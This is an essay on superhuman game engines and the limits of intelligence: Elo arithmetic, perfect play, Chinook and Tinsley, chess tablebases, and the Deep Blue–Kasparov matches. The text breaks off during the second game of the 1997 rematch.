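# What Superhuman Game Engines Show About How People Imagine the Limits of Intelligence

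## How playing strength is measured, and what there is to predict

Computer programs have played checkers and chess better than any person since the 1990s, and Go since the 2010s. Players and programmers left a long record of what they expected from these machines, how they explained the machines' moves, and how far beyond their own level they thought play could go. Because games end in results, anyone can now check much of that record against what happened.

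An engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go. It is superhuman if it reliably beats the best human players under stated conditions, for instance with a given amount of thinking time. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens the best result it can still get against the best replies. A superhuman engine can fall well short of perfect play, and people have guessed at how far short, among other things.

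### How an engine chooses a move

Most chess engines combine search with evaluation. Search means trying each move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. When the search stops, the evaluation gives every final position a score that estimates who stands better. The engine then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the line with the highest score and Black the lowest. Chess offers 20 moves at the start and usually more later, so a complete search cannot go very deep. According to the documentation of Stockfish, a free engine and the strongest in chess, the practical limit is eight to ten half-moves, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish therefore discards most branches, searches other unpromising ones only shallowly, and follows forcing lines such as checks much further. At high depths it considers about 1.5 moves per half-move out of the 20 to 40 available.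 As a result, it sometimes misses a short forced mate that a complete search would have found.

Experts used to write the evaluation by hand, as a formula based on chess concepts. In 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a neural network for the same purpose, trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish now scales its score so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. Go engines and some chess engines search differently, by following many plausible continuations and gathering statistics on how these turn out, but they still need both search and evaluation.

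### What an Elo rating says

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings gives an expected score, with a win counting one point and a draw half a point. For the weaker player the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

When two players are 800 points apart, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(800/400)), or 1/101. Over a hundred games, the weaker player should score about one point, which could come from one win or two draws. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford puts a beginner at around 1000 and a strong club player at 1800. Garry Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882. The best engines are rated above 3600, so the gap between Carlsen's peak and the engines is almost as large as the gap between a beginner and a strong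 club player.

It is easy to read too much into an Elo rating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, illustrates the mistake in his short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. The main character, a club player called Mr. Humman, objects that nobody has a single quantity inside their head that determines how well they play. Another character answers that Elo doesn't require one. It requires only that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Real players have different strengths in different positions, but one of any two players is usually better in most kinds of position, so the predictions work.

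They work best for modest gaps. In an older version of the system, which ChessBase's *MinStrength* describes, each player's performance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, and the expected score is the chance that one player's draw from the curve beats the other's. The two versions agree where most human games take place and part company further out:

| Rating gap | Weaker side's score, formula above | Weaker side's score, bell curves |
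|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.23% |

At a rating gap of 800 points, the choice of curve changes the weaker player's expected score by a factor of four. A forecast for a very lopsided match therefore depends partly on convention, unless someone has played the hundreds of games needed to measure the score directly.

Ratings also have no natural zero. They measure players relative to others in the same pool, so ratings from pools with different members can't be compared directly. The Stockfish project considers it almost impossible to rate its engine on the human scale, because a person would have to play the engine until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

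### Why ratings bunch together near perfect play

The formula sets no maximum rating. Someone who scores 91% against the best player in the world should be rated about 400 points higher, someone who does the same to that player should be rated another 400 higher, and so on. A player who wins every game in an event has no finite rating for it. The ChessBase article gives the example of its writer, who won all three games in an amateur tournament, for a performance rating of infinity. Playing strength does have a limit, which is perfect play. The rules of the game determine what perfect play is, and more computing power can't improve on it.

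Perfect play in chess very probably leads to a draw, which limits how high ratings can go. Frederic Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that a strong enough player can steer any game to a draw, so even a perfect opponent can't be rated much higher. He puts the limit at around 4000. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, made a similar argument earlier, using the rating formula. If a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against some opponent, the player scores 1% of the possible points, which corresponds to a rating gap of 800. The opponent's rating therefore cannot exceed 3600, however well it plays.

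Regan later applied the reasoning to engines in seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He finds it plausible that Stockfish 17, with long thinking times and a little randomness in its choices, could score at least 25% against any opponent. If so, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it, and he gives 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. The 200-point limit follows arithmetically from the 25% figure, but that figure is a judgment, and Regan warns that his own data on move quality become noise above about 3100.

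A participant in *Perfect play*, a thread on a forum for engine developers, pointed out that a player who merely avoids changing the theoretical result might draw every game against Stockfish, because it doesn't have to choose moves that make Stockfish go wrong. A perfect player that also set problems for its opponent would score more. So perfect play in chess doesn't have one rating, even in principle, because the number depends on the opponent and on which of the equally sound moves the player prefers. Rating scales also differ in what strength 4000 represents, and some lists had already placed Stockfish 15.1, a version from 2022, above that number.

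Frequent draws shrink the rating gaps in ordinary engine matches. The Stockfish documentation gives the example of a convincing victory with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5%, which converts to a lead of about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the same 19 wins and 2 losses would give a lead of roughly 390. To get around this, testers start games from openings that already favour one side. They typically play each opening twice, with colours reversed, and count the two games as a pair. The release notes of Stockfish 19, from 2026, report a gain of up to 44 points over the previous version and more than three times as many pairs won as lost. The previous version evidently had room for improvement, but a small Elo gain at this level is weak evidence of how much.

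### Stones, points and missing pieces

Long before Elo, players also measured the gap in strength between them by giving the weaker side a head start. In Go, the weaker player takes Black and has extra stones on the board, usually two to nine, before White's first move. Go players also adjust komi, the points White receives for moving second, which gives a finer scale than whole stones. Komi in an even game is commonly 6.5 or 7.5, and the half point rules out draws. In chess, the stronger side gives piece odds by starting without a named piece, anything from a pawn to the queen. In both games, the gap between two players is the handicap that makes their results even.

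Handicaps can measure a gap in strength that Elo cannot. If one side wins every even game, playing more of them adds no information, but increasing the handicap will eventually produce a contest. Handicaps also express the gap in terms a player can picture. A Go professional may have a very definite sense of what two stones are worth but none of what 400 rating points mean.

An extra knight is normally enough to win a game of chess against any defence, so an engine that starts without one can succeed only if its opponent errs. The handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends on how often its opponent makes mistakes. A faster time control gives people less time to catch their mistakes, so it should make the same engine appear further ahead of them.

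Two players can also be close in handicap stones but far apart in Elo. Go with a fractional komi has no draws, so a player with a small but steady edge may win nearly every game, and ratings can keep spreading all the way up to perfect play. In the Go forum thread *Human level far below the optimum*, a player posting as zermelo imagined someone more than 1000 Elo points below perfect play to whom "god" still could not give a single stone. Zermelo would call that player close to perfection, but by the Elo formula the player would score about one point in 300 games against perfect play. Anyone who estimates the distance to perfect play has to say in which unit, because an estimate that looks foolish in Elo may look sensible in stones.

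### Four things to get right or wrong

Somebody thinking about a stronger player can make four different predictions:

1. Who will win.
2. By what margin, whether in expected score, rating points or handicap.
3. Which moves the stronger player will choose.
4. Why a move was good, once it is on the board.

Mr. Humman, the club player in Yudkowsky's story, correctly names a visiting International Master as the favourite in their game but badly underestimates the gap between them. He puts the odds at sixty to forty. Against an opponent rated 2400, those odds would imply a rating of 2330 for Humman, far above his real rating. He believes he has learned all the important ideas in chess, so he thinks a better player could only be a bit faster or more practised. He can't picture a better move than the ones he would think of himself. His assumed ceiling, the level at which he believes play tops out,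 is only just above his own strength. The story is fiction written to make a point, but it shows how a correct guess about the winner can hide a large error about the difference in strength.

The third prediction can be partly right. An observer might match many of a champion's moves, such as obvious recaptures, and still miss the few that decide the game. Even the top engines pick different best moves in roughly a quarter of positions, as Regan notes in his University at Buffalo seminar.

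For the fourth, the essay *Strong Uncontainability* gives an extreme example of failure. A person from the 10th century who saw the blueprint of an air conditioner would not expect it to cool a house, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody then knew. Chess is easier because the observer already has all the rules and can in principle play a strange move forward until its purpose appears. But that may take twenty moves of best play from both sides, and an observer who stops too early can easily make up a reason for the move.

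### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

One well-known claim is that the third prediction is impossible even when the first is easy. The idea that it is impossible comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Early in his career he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, describes writers who looked ahead to superhuman minds and met "an opaque wall across the future".

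Yudkowsky turned this into an argument about games. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states that if you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore cannot foresee a stronger one's moves without a machine's help. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents the same idea as a formal impossibility result. The argument does not apply to games that people can already play perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, because nobody can be stronger than they are.

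Yudkowsky supplies the other half himself in *Belief in Intelligence*. He asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster, given that he is too weak to tell their moves apart and would guess the same move for both. He answers that the belief is about the end of the game, where he expects a final position in which Kasparov has won. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, because he knows where the friend wants to go and trusts the friend to know the way.

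*Vingean Uncertainty* sharpens the argument with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for the two machines are identical on any single turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that the move has a strength you missed, whereas you suspect a blunder when RandomBlue does so. Your prediction of the result therefore doesn't follow from your predictions of the separate moves. The two would agree for an ideal reasoner who could follow every consequence, which no human player can do.

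A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, a companion essay from 2008, pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, and that each of its surprises also makes you more confident of the result, which is that you will win. Others, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, gave the example of a pinball machine, where nobody can predict the bounces but everybody knows the ball ends at the bottom. One reply was that you can work out where the ball goes from the odds for each bounce, but you can't work out who wins from the odds for each of Kasparov's moves. That seems right, and it answers the pinball objection. The random opponent is harder to answer, because it shows that surprise alone is not a sign of strength. Yudkowsky (2015) accepts this in *Cognitive Uncontainability*, where he says that a program may be hard to predict simply because it searches in places people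 don't, and still be the weaker player.

So the argument works only if we have separate evidence that the other player is stronger. Kasparov's long record of results provides that evidence. A new machine may have no such record before its first serious match against a champion, and then people disagree about exactly whether it is stronger. Even when we know the other player is stronger, the argument doesn't establish by how much, or guarantee that anyone will understand a good move after seeing it. A person can succeed on any one of the four counts and fail on the next, so each of the seven cases, beginning with the games where perfect play is known, must be judged separately on all four.

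## Checkers and small chess endings, where perfect play is known

Nobody knows what perfect play is in Go or in chess as a whole, so people can compare forecasts about those games only with the best engine of the day. Checkers and small chess endings allow a stricter test, because computers have established the result of perfect play in checkers and the exact value of every chess position with up to seven pieces, including kings. Experts in both games had recorded their beliefs before computers produced these results.

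### Tinsley and Chinook

Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor and Baptist minister, was the outstanding checkers player from 1950 until he died in 1995. Jonathan Schaeffer's *Marion Tinsley* (1996) counts only seven losses in those 45 years, over thousands of tournament, match, exhibition and casual games. An August 1994 Deseret News report, *champion vs machine in checkers*, gives nine losses in 36 years. Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, knew Tinsley as an opponent because he led the team that built the program Chinook.

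Tinsley's record is imperfect evidence, though, because most of his opponents thought they couldn't win and played for a draw, which rarely exposes a champion's weaknesses. Tinsley grew so bored that he once quit the game for twelve years. Chinook took risks against him that people wouldn't, and he said that playing it made him feel young again.

Their first match, in 1990, ran to fourteen games. Tinsley won one and drew the rest. In the game he won, Schaeffer was moving the pieces for Chinook, and as soon as he played the tenth move, Tinsley told him he would regret it. Schaeffer, who had written Chinook, underestimated Tinsley because he trusted the program's evaluation. It was searching twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as stronger. Several moves later the evaluation fell to equality, then favoured Tinsley, and Schaeffer's team resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that he had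 seen through to the end of the game on move 11. Chinook would have had to search sixty moves ahead to discover that its tenth move lost.

Schaeffer asked Tinsley several times how he did it but never got an adequate answer. Tinsley said he just "knew" the right move. Schaeffer attributes this to memory and an enormous amount of study. Tinsley could recite games from the 1940s move by move, sometimes with the opponent's name and the date.

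Tinsley and Chinook met again in London in August 1992, and Tinsley came from behind to win four games to two, with 33 draws. The Spectator (1992) printed the eighth game and described it as the first win by a program against a human world champion in an official title match in any mental sport. This time Tinsley made the weak tenth move, and Chinook's evaluation of its own chances rose with every move after it. According to a University of Alberta account of the match, the press had man and machine backwards, because Tinsley had the perfect logic and infallible memory, while Chinook played like a young, arrogant master who still had some growing up to do.

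Tinsley lost five games in about forty years of playing almost entirely against people, then lost two more, his last, in one month to a program that took chances. His record against people had made him look somewhat closer to perfect than he was.

Before the next match, in Boston in August 1994, Tinsley said he would never lose a match to Chinook or anyone else as long as he stayed healthy. He also knew that Chinook now had a database of exact results for positions with eight pieces or fewer, which Deseret News put at some 250 billion entries. "It's like playing a library," he told the paper, adding that no human could begin to match it. Schaeffer told the paper that a win for the computer was only a matter of time. He had reason to think so, because Chinook had not lost any of its last 125 games, according to *How Checkers Was Solved*, an article in The Atlantic.

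The match tested neither forecast. Tinsley withdrew because of his health after six draws, and a week later he learned that he had cancer. The title passed to Chinook. Don Lafferty, another leading player, then took Tinsley's place for twenty games, and the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* gives the score as one win each and 18 draws. Tinsley's claim was never refuted, but only because he fell ill. Schaeffer's expectation was reasonable but still unproven in 1994. Chinook held the world title but was not yet superhuman, since it had shared first place with Tinsley and Lafferty at that year's US championship and had not beaten either of them in a match.

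### How close Tinsley was to perfect play

Thirteen years later, Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989.

The computers did not have to visit all those positions. To prove that a player can hold a draw, they needed only one good reply to each move the opponent might make. They could also stop following a line once it reached the library of solved endings. In championship checkers, officials choose the first three moves by lot to keep the games varied. The project's news page (University of Alberta, 2007) reports that the proof required solving 19 of these three-move openings and that the rest were left for later. The proof therefore gives the result for the normal starting position, but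 not for every opening that Tinsley had to play.

If the starting position is a draw, a perfect player never loses. In the 59 match games that Tinsley and Chinook played between 1990 and 1994, Tinsley won five, lost two and drew 52. Provided the openings in the two lost games were sound, he made at least one losing mistake in each. He may well have made others in games he didn't lose, since Chinook was far from perfect in those years and could have failed to take advantage of them. Two games in 59 is therefore only a minimum for how often he made a losing mistake.

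The Elo formula can convert a guess about the remainder into a rating gap. Suppose a perfect opponent that also knew how to set Tinsley problems would have beaten him in one game out of ten and drawn the other nine. His expected score would have been 45%, a gap of 35 points. If it had beaten him in half of all games and drawn the rest, the gap would still have been only 191 points. In chess, Magnus Carlsen's peak rating is more than 700 points below those of the best engines, which aren't perfect either.

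These numbers make Tinsley look slightly closer to perfect play than he was, because strong checkers players often draw, and draws narrow the differences between ratings. By the same calculation, Lafferty, who finished level with Chinook, was also near the limit. But Tinsley won most of his nine world championship matches by what Schaeffer calls embarrassingly large margins, so one expert could still be much better than another. People who thought Tinsley was close to the limit of the game were about right, which is unusual in the history of game engines.

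### How to build a table of perfect play

Chess has far too many positions for a proof of the checkers kind. With only a few pieces left, however, a computer can work backwards from checkmate and find the exact result of every position. The product is a tablebase. Thomas Ströhlein began to use the method in Germany in 1970, and Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, best known as the man behind the Unix operating system, took it much further with his chess machine Belle. Thompson's own explanation, which Frederic Friedel retells in ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, uses the ending of king and queen against king and rook:

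1. The program generates every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million of them.
2. It finds the positions in which the side with the rook is already in checkmate and marks them 0.
3. From each of these it takes back one legal move. In the positions this produces, the side with the queen can mate at once, so the program marks them 1.
4. It looks for positions in which the side with the rook is to move and every legal move leads to a position marked 1. It marks these 2, because mate will follow in two half-moves whatever the defender does.
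5. It repeats the last two steps with higher and higher numbers until a pass produces no new marks.

When the attacker is to move, the analysis marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position already marked, because the attacker can choose that move. When the defender is to move, it marks the position only if every move leads to a marked one. The side with the queen cannot win any position still unmarked at the end.

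Thompson's mainframe took half a day to number more than 1.7 million positions. The highest number was 61, so the longest win takes 31 moves. To play perfectly, the attacker looks up all the available moves and picks the one with the lowest number, while the defender picks the one with the highest. The machine doesn't have to estimate a position's value or search.

### Browne's wager

Chess players had known since the 18th century that a queen beats a rook, and grandmasters usually considered the win trivial. Walter Browne, a US champion, bet that he could win it against Belle, which would defend with the rook by looking up the reply that would delay defeat longest. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Browne started from one of the hardest positions, which perfect play wins in 31 moves. After 45 moves he saw that he would not win in time and conceded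 the draw. He studied the ending, played again later the same month from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX's notes on both games, dates them to 1978, although Friedel recalls Thompson working on this ending in the early 1980s.

Part of the difficulty is the third-rank defence, in which the rook stays on the third row from the edge, in front of its own king, and keeps the attacking king out. In one standard position the queen looks dominant on the seventh row, but the cleanest way to win is to pull it back towards the middle of the board. The grandmaster John Nunn, who used the tablebases to write a book on such endings, thinks a strong player can probably work out at the board how to break a defence on the second row, but has to know beforehand how to break one on the third. The most stubborn defences can also involve moving the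 rook far away from its king, which looks risky because a queen check might then attack both at once.

ChessBase reports that Friedel got Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov to sit down together at his computer and try to win with the queen. They tried hurriedly, in a press room after a round, and did not succeed. Artur Yusupov, another of the world's best players, also failed. Yet Kasparov had reached the same ending in a 1983 match against Viktor Korchnoi, who played on to see whether his young opponent knew how to win it and resigned after about ten moves. The computer defended better than Korchnoi had. Grandmasters thought the ending was easy because their human opponents didn't know how to defend it well.

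The experts were right about the result but badly underestimated how far their own technique was from perfect. They could correct this error, however. Peter Leko, at fourteen, told Friedel that of course he could win the ending, then failed against the computer. He worked out the method in his head that night and won flawlessly the next morning. Not all elite grandmasters learned the lesson. Peter Svidler in 2001 and Alexander Morozevich in 2006 had the queen in tournament games against human defenders and only drew.

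### Two bishops against a knight

With one more piece on the board, the experts turned out to be wrong about the result itself. The accepted theory of two bishops against a knight went back to Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz, who published a book of chess studies in 1851. They held that the bishops usually win, but not if the defender reaches a refuge near a corner, with the knight one square diagonally in from the corner and the king beside it. According to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article by John Roycroft in EG, the magazine he edited for endgame specialists, every authority since then had agreed with them.

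Roycroft had come close to the truth in a 1972 book, where he showed that the bishops can force the defender out of the corner. He left open whether the defender could then set up the same refuge in another corner, but wrote that "it looks as if he can". When Thompson later asked him which five-piece ending a computer should examine, Roycroft had no doubt that it should be this one.

Belle's analysis showed that the defender can't do it. Apart from some exceptional short draws the whole ending is a win, in up to 66 moves. Roycroft divided the longest lines into five phases:

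- White needs 11 or 12 moves to free a bishop that starts out shut in.
- Over the next 14 or 15 moves, the defender reaches the Kling and Horwitz refuge in one of the corners.
- White drives him out by a manoeuvre much like the one in Roycroft's book.
- For some 23 moves the defender tries to rebuild the refuge elsewhere and often seems about to manage it.
- In the last dozen moves White wins the knight.

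Roycroft had not found the fourth phase in any book, and he described its "excruciating slowness and mystery". He warned readers not to trust computers blindly in unexplored territory, but he found this demonstration convincing.

Kling and Horwitz's error was only to make an exception for one defensive set-up, but a defender can often reach that set-up, and the error stood for 132 years. However, when a win takes 66 moves without a capture, the fifty-move rule lets the defender claim a draw before it is complete. A teacher who told students that the defender could expect to draw the hardest positions was therefore giving fair practical advice, even though the theory behind it was wrong.

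Roycroft then set out to master the ending. Thompson's data gave him the exact value of any position and the best moves in it. He studied the ending at length but did not master it. In EG he had mentioned a hope, common among researchers at the time, that someone could distil such a database into an expert system that would play as well without it. Some of them also had a term for the opposite possibility, "ultra-complex domains", meaning subjects for which no effective human concepts exist and experts could not construct any. Nunn was more hopeful. He worked through more than twenty of Thompson's endings in three books, and at the close of the third he expected writers to go on explaining endings in "more human friendly terms". His books did so for many of the five-piece endings.

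### Wins that take hundreds of moves

Reuben Fine's *Basic Chess Endings*, the standard American manual from 1941, states as a general rule that a player with no pawns left needs an advantage of a rook or more to force mate. Fine knew of exceptions and listed some elsewhere in the book. In the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, so the rule calls for a lead of about five points. The exact results look like this:

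| Pieces | Ending | Lead in points | Earlier opinion | Exact result | Longest win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Queen v rook | 4 | Easy win | Win | 31 moves |
| 5 | Two bishops v knight | 3 | Draw if the defender reaches the refuge | Win | 66 moves |
| 6 | Rook and bishop v two knights | 2 | Draw, or unknown | Win | 223 moves |
| 7 | Queen and knight v rook, bishop and knight | 1 | Draw by Fine's rule | Win | 517 moves |

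The move counts end at mate or at a capture that leaves an easier win. The results hold for typical positions, with some exceptions in each ending. A revised edition of Fine's book repeated the rule in 2003, twenty years after Belle's result.

The table includes only surprises, so it isn't a fair basis for judging endgame theory as a whole. In 1847 Howard Staunton correctly concluded that two bishops and a knight normally beat a rook, and that a bishop and two knights normally don't. Winning with the two bishops and knight can take 68 moves, so Staunton cannot have worked it all out. He had good judgement, and it was sometimes right about endings far too long for him to calculate.

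Judgement of that kind seems to fail at around six pieces. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) reports six-piece results that earlier techniques could not have reached, including a win that takes 243 moves. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch writer and chess player, published the moves of two such wins. He wrote that playing through them was "like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian", and that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

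Friedel had tested this in something close to an experiment. He visited Kasparov's training camp, where four of the world's best analysts were helping the champion prepare for a title match, and showed them two six-piece positions from the middle of a 200-move win. White needed eight accurate moves to get from one to the other, and any deviation would have let Black draw. Friedel asked only which position came first. After a few minutes the whole team broke into laughter and said it was impossible to tell.

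A player can follow a plan without seeing every move of it if there are signs that it is working, such as a king getting steadily closer to the edge. Roycroft could still describe such signs for the two bishops, at least in outline. Kasparov's team saw none in the six-piece positions. The winning side makes progress in the sense that the number in the tablebase falls by one with each move, but nothing visible on the board corresponds to that progress.

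Krabbé (2006) announced a record seven-piece win in 517 moves in *An ultimate Steel King*, a page of his online chess diary. Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval had found it barely two months after they found their first win longer than 300 moves. White's king visits all but twelve squares of the board, and Black's position collapses suddenly after move 508. By 2014 Krabbé had reported a forced mate in 549 moves.

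Results with eight pieces have since begun to appear. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* shows a position in which White has a rook for a minor piece and a pawn two squares from promotion. White is winning, as any club player would guess, but it takes 273 moves to reach a position where the win is clear. The article describes feeling wonder at how rich chess is, more than inadequacy. In *8-piece endgame tablebases*, a forum thread on the first findings, Blass (2022) quotes a poster who gives 584 moves as the longest mate with eight pieces and doubts that the length will double with every added piece. If that figure is right, the eighth piece added only a few dozen moves to the record.

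### Why the two games came out so differently

One reason is that perfect play was far easier in Tinsley's test than in Browne's. Tinsley started from balanced openings, where he needed only to avoid losing, and a drawn position usually offers several moves that keep the draw. Krabbé made this point about chess by typing out the start of a dull game between imaginary club players, without looking at a board, and remarking that every move in it was probably perfect. Browne, by contrast, had to convert a win within fifty moves from one of the hardest positions in the ending.

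That can't be the whole explanation, because Tinsley could also do the harder thing. In 1990 he saw a win that Chinook would have needed sixty moves of search to find. He had spent much of his life studying positions of that kind, eight hours a day in his youth according to one story. Nobody had studied rook and bishop against two knights that much. The ending almost never occurs in games, so no opponent had ever tested the old verdict on it. Queen against rook does occur, but defenders had mostly played it badly, and grandmasters mistook their success for mastery.

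Tinsley and Browne probably felt much the same confidence. Each had a long record of success, built largely against people who could not punish his mistakes. Against opponents that could, Tinsley lost only two of 59 games, while Browne failed at his first attempt. Tinsley might have laughed too if he had been given a test like the one Friedel gave Kasparov's team, with two positions from deep inside the longest win in the database, but nobody seems to have tried this with a checkers champion.

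## Deep Blue and Kasparov, 1997: reading a mind into a machine

Chess as a whole has no table of perfect play, so in the 1990s nobody could measure how far Garry Kasparov was from playing perfectly. People argued instead about when a machine would beat him and, after one did, about what had gone on inside it. IBM built that machine, Deep Blue, to beat him. It lost a six-game match to Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 and won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½.

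### Forty years of forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after that deadline, in a match that was not for the world title. In 1968, David Levy, an International Master (one rank below grandmaster), bet several researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. The best programs then played like ordinary club players. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, but in 1989 he lost four games to none to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor.

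Levy's question was easier than Simon and Newell's. He only had to forecast progress up to his own level, which he knew well, and he could measure that progress by playing against the programs.

Grandmasters tended to err in the other direction. In 1988 Kasparov said that no computer would beat a grandmaster in a tournament before 2000, but Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year. According to Klint Finley in Wired (2012), Kasparov once bragged that he would never lose to a machine. His results supported him for a while, and he easily beat Deep Thought in a two-game match in 1989.

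The people who built the machines seem to have best judged how long it would take to beat the top players. Murray Campbell worked on Deep Thought as a graduate student, then joined IBM with some of his colleagues. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, he recalls that IBM wanted to know whether the very best players had some ability that computers would not match in the foreseeable future. His group expected the job to take a few years, while other researchers expected it to take decades. It took seven and a half years. Campbell was speaking twenty years after the win and may have remembered his group as more confident than it was, but IBM is unlikely to have hired its members if they had predicted decades of work.

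### The pawn in Philadelphia

Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. On move 23 it pushed a pawn to a square where Kasparov could take it. According to heise online's *Checkmate in 37 moves*, the move unsettled him and he suspected human intervention.

Kasparov described the moment in an essay for Time the following month. A strong human player might give up a pawn like that to open lines against the enemy king without knowing exactly where it would lead, and he wrote that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence" across the table. He found out afterward that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back, which it did three moves later, so in its calculations the pawn was not a sacrifice. Kasparov asked in the essay whether a move is intelligent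 if the machine plays it for completely different reasons from his own.

Levy, watching the same match, compared the machine to Bobby Fischer, the American world champion of the 1970s. "It plays like Fischer," he told Maclean's (*Chess Master Beats Computer*, 1996), explaining that its moves were very clear and direct. This may well have been a fair description of how the moves looked. Kasparov had gone further and inferred from the look of one move what kind of thinking lay behind it, and he had then published the correction himself. Fourteen months later he made a similar inference from another move.

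Kasparov lost the first game of the 1996 match but won the match 4–2, and told reporters there were still "some horizons it will be very difficult for a computer to cross". Tony Marsland, a computer chess researcher at the University of Alberta, thought only the world's top twenty or so players could still compete with computers. He expected it to take "another five or 10 years" before computers could beat anybody.

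### What people expected of the rematch

Kasparov had grown stronger as the 1996 match went on, and most observers believed his dominance would have grown further with more games. Schaeffer and Plaat write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, their report on the rematch, that most experts now expected him to score at least four points out of six. By the Elo formula, that implies a lead of at least 120 rating points. Campbell expected a drawn match, and still did on the morning of the last game.

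The experts based their predictions on an earlier version of Deep Blue. IBM had since roughly doubled the machine's speed, to as many as 200 million positions a second, and added chess knowledge to its chips. An American grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had worked full-time since August 1996 on finding its weaknesses. Outsiders had seen only a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, in exhibition games. Kasparov assumed that Deep Blue would play much like the commercial programs he could practise against, and Schaeffer and Plaat list this assumption among the reasons he lost.

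The experts picked the wrong winner and slightly misjudged the margin. The rematch result corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points for Deep Blue, but six games are far too few to establish a lead that small.

### A random move in game 1

Kasparov won the first game in New York, and it looked as if the experts had been right. By move 44 Deep Blue, playing Black, had a hopeless position. It could have prolonged the game by giving check with its rook. Instead it moved the rook to the far end of the board (44...Rd1), and its team resigned after Kasparov's reply.

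Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, explained this in his 2002 book *Behind Deep Blue*. In a training game some weeks before the match, Deep Blue Junior had given up a pawn for no apparent reason. A bug in how the program handled its thinking time had made it play a random move. The same bug occurred on move 44 against Kasparov. Joseph Hoane, the third main designer, fixed it late that night.

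For one move, Deep Blue had become something like RandomBlue, the machine in Yudkowsky's thought experiment that picks its moves at random. Anyone who believed they were still watching Deep Blue would look for a hidden strength in the move. Campbell says in Stephanie Foo's radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014) that he heard Kasparov's team did this, sitting up to analyse the move. Frederic Friedel, who was on the team, wrote at the time that they found the rook check also lost, after a long forced sequence. They concluded that Deep Blue had seen this and had picked the less painful way to lose.

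Robert Hyatt, an expert on chess programs, made much the same mistake as Kasparov's team in a 2012 forum discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* Hyatt had written strong chess programs and proofread Hsu's manuscript, yet he first called the story of the random move nonsense. He suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see, which would mean that it had searched extremely deeply. After another participant quoted the relevant pages of Hsu's book, Hyatt accepted that there had been a bug. His opponent in the argument pointed out that his first reaction made the story about Kasparov's team more believable.

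Moves are particularly hard to judge in a losing position. If every move loses, a blunder doesn't change the result, and an analyst can always find a line where the alternative was just as bad. Anyone who sees a strong engine play a strange move has to decide how to interpret it, as the Go champion Shin Jinseo did with a move by the engine KataGo in 2026. This is much easier when the move changes the result.

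### A quiet move in game 2

Deep Blue played White the next day. Kasparov chose a slow, closed opening, the kind computers were reputed to play badly, but was gradually left with no active plan. On move 36, Deep Blue could have gone after one of his weak pawns by moving its queen to b6. Kasparov expected a computer to take the material. That would have let him push his e5 pawn, freeing his bishop and giving his queen a route into the game.

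Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5) and then put its bishop on e4 (37.Be4), directly in front of the pawn that Kasparov wanted to push. Grandmaster John Nunn, who annotated the game for ChessBase, wrote that the bishop move "cuts the rope which might have saved the drowning Kasparov", and noted that most programs of the day immediately chose to win material.

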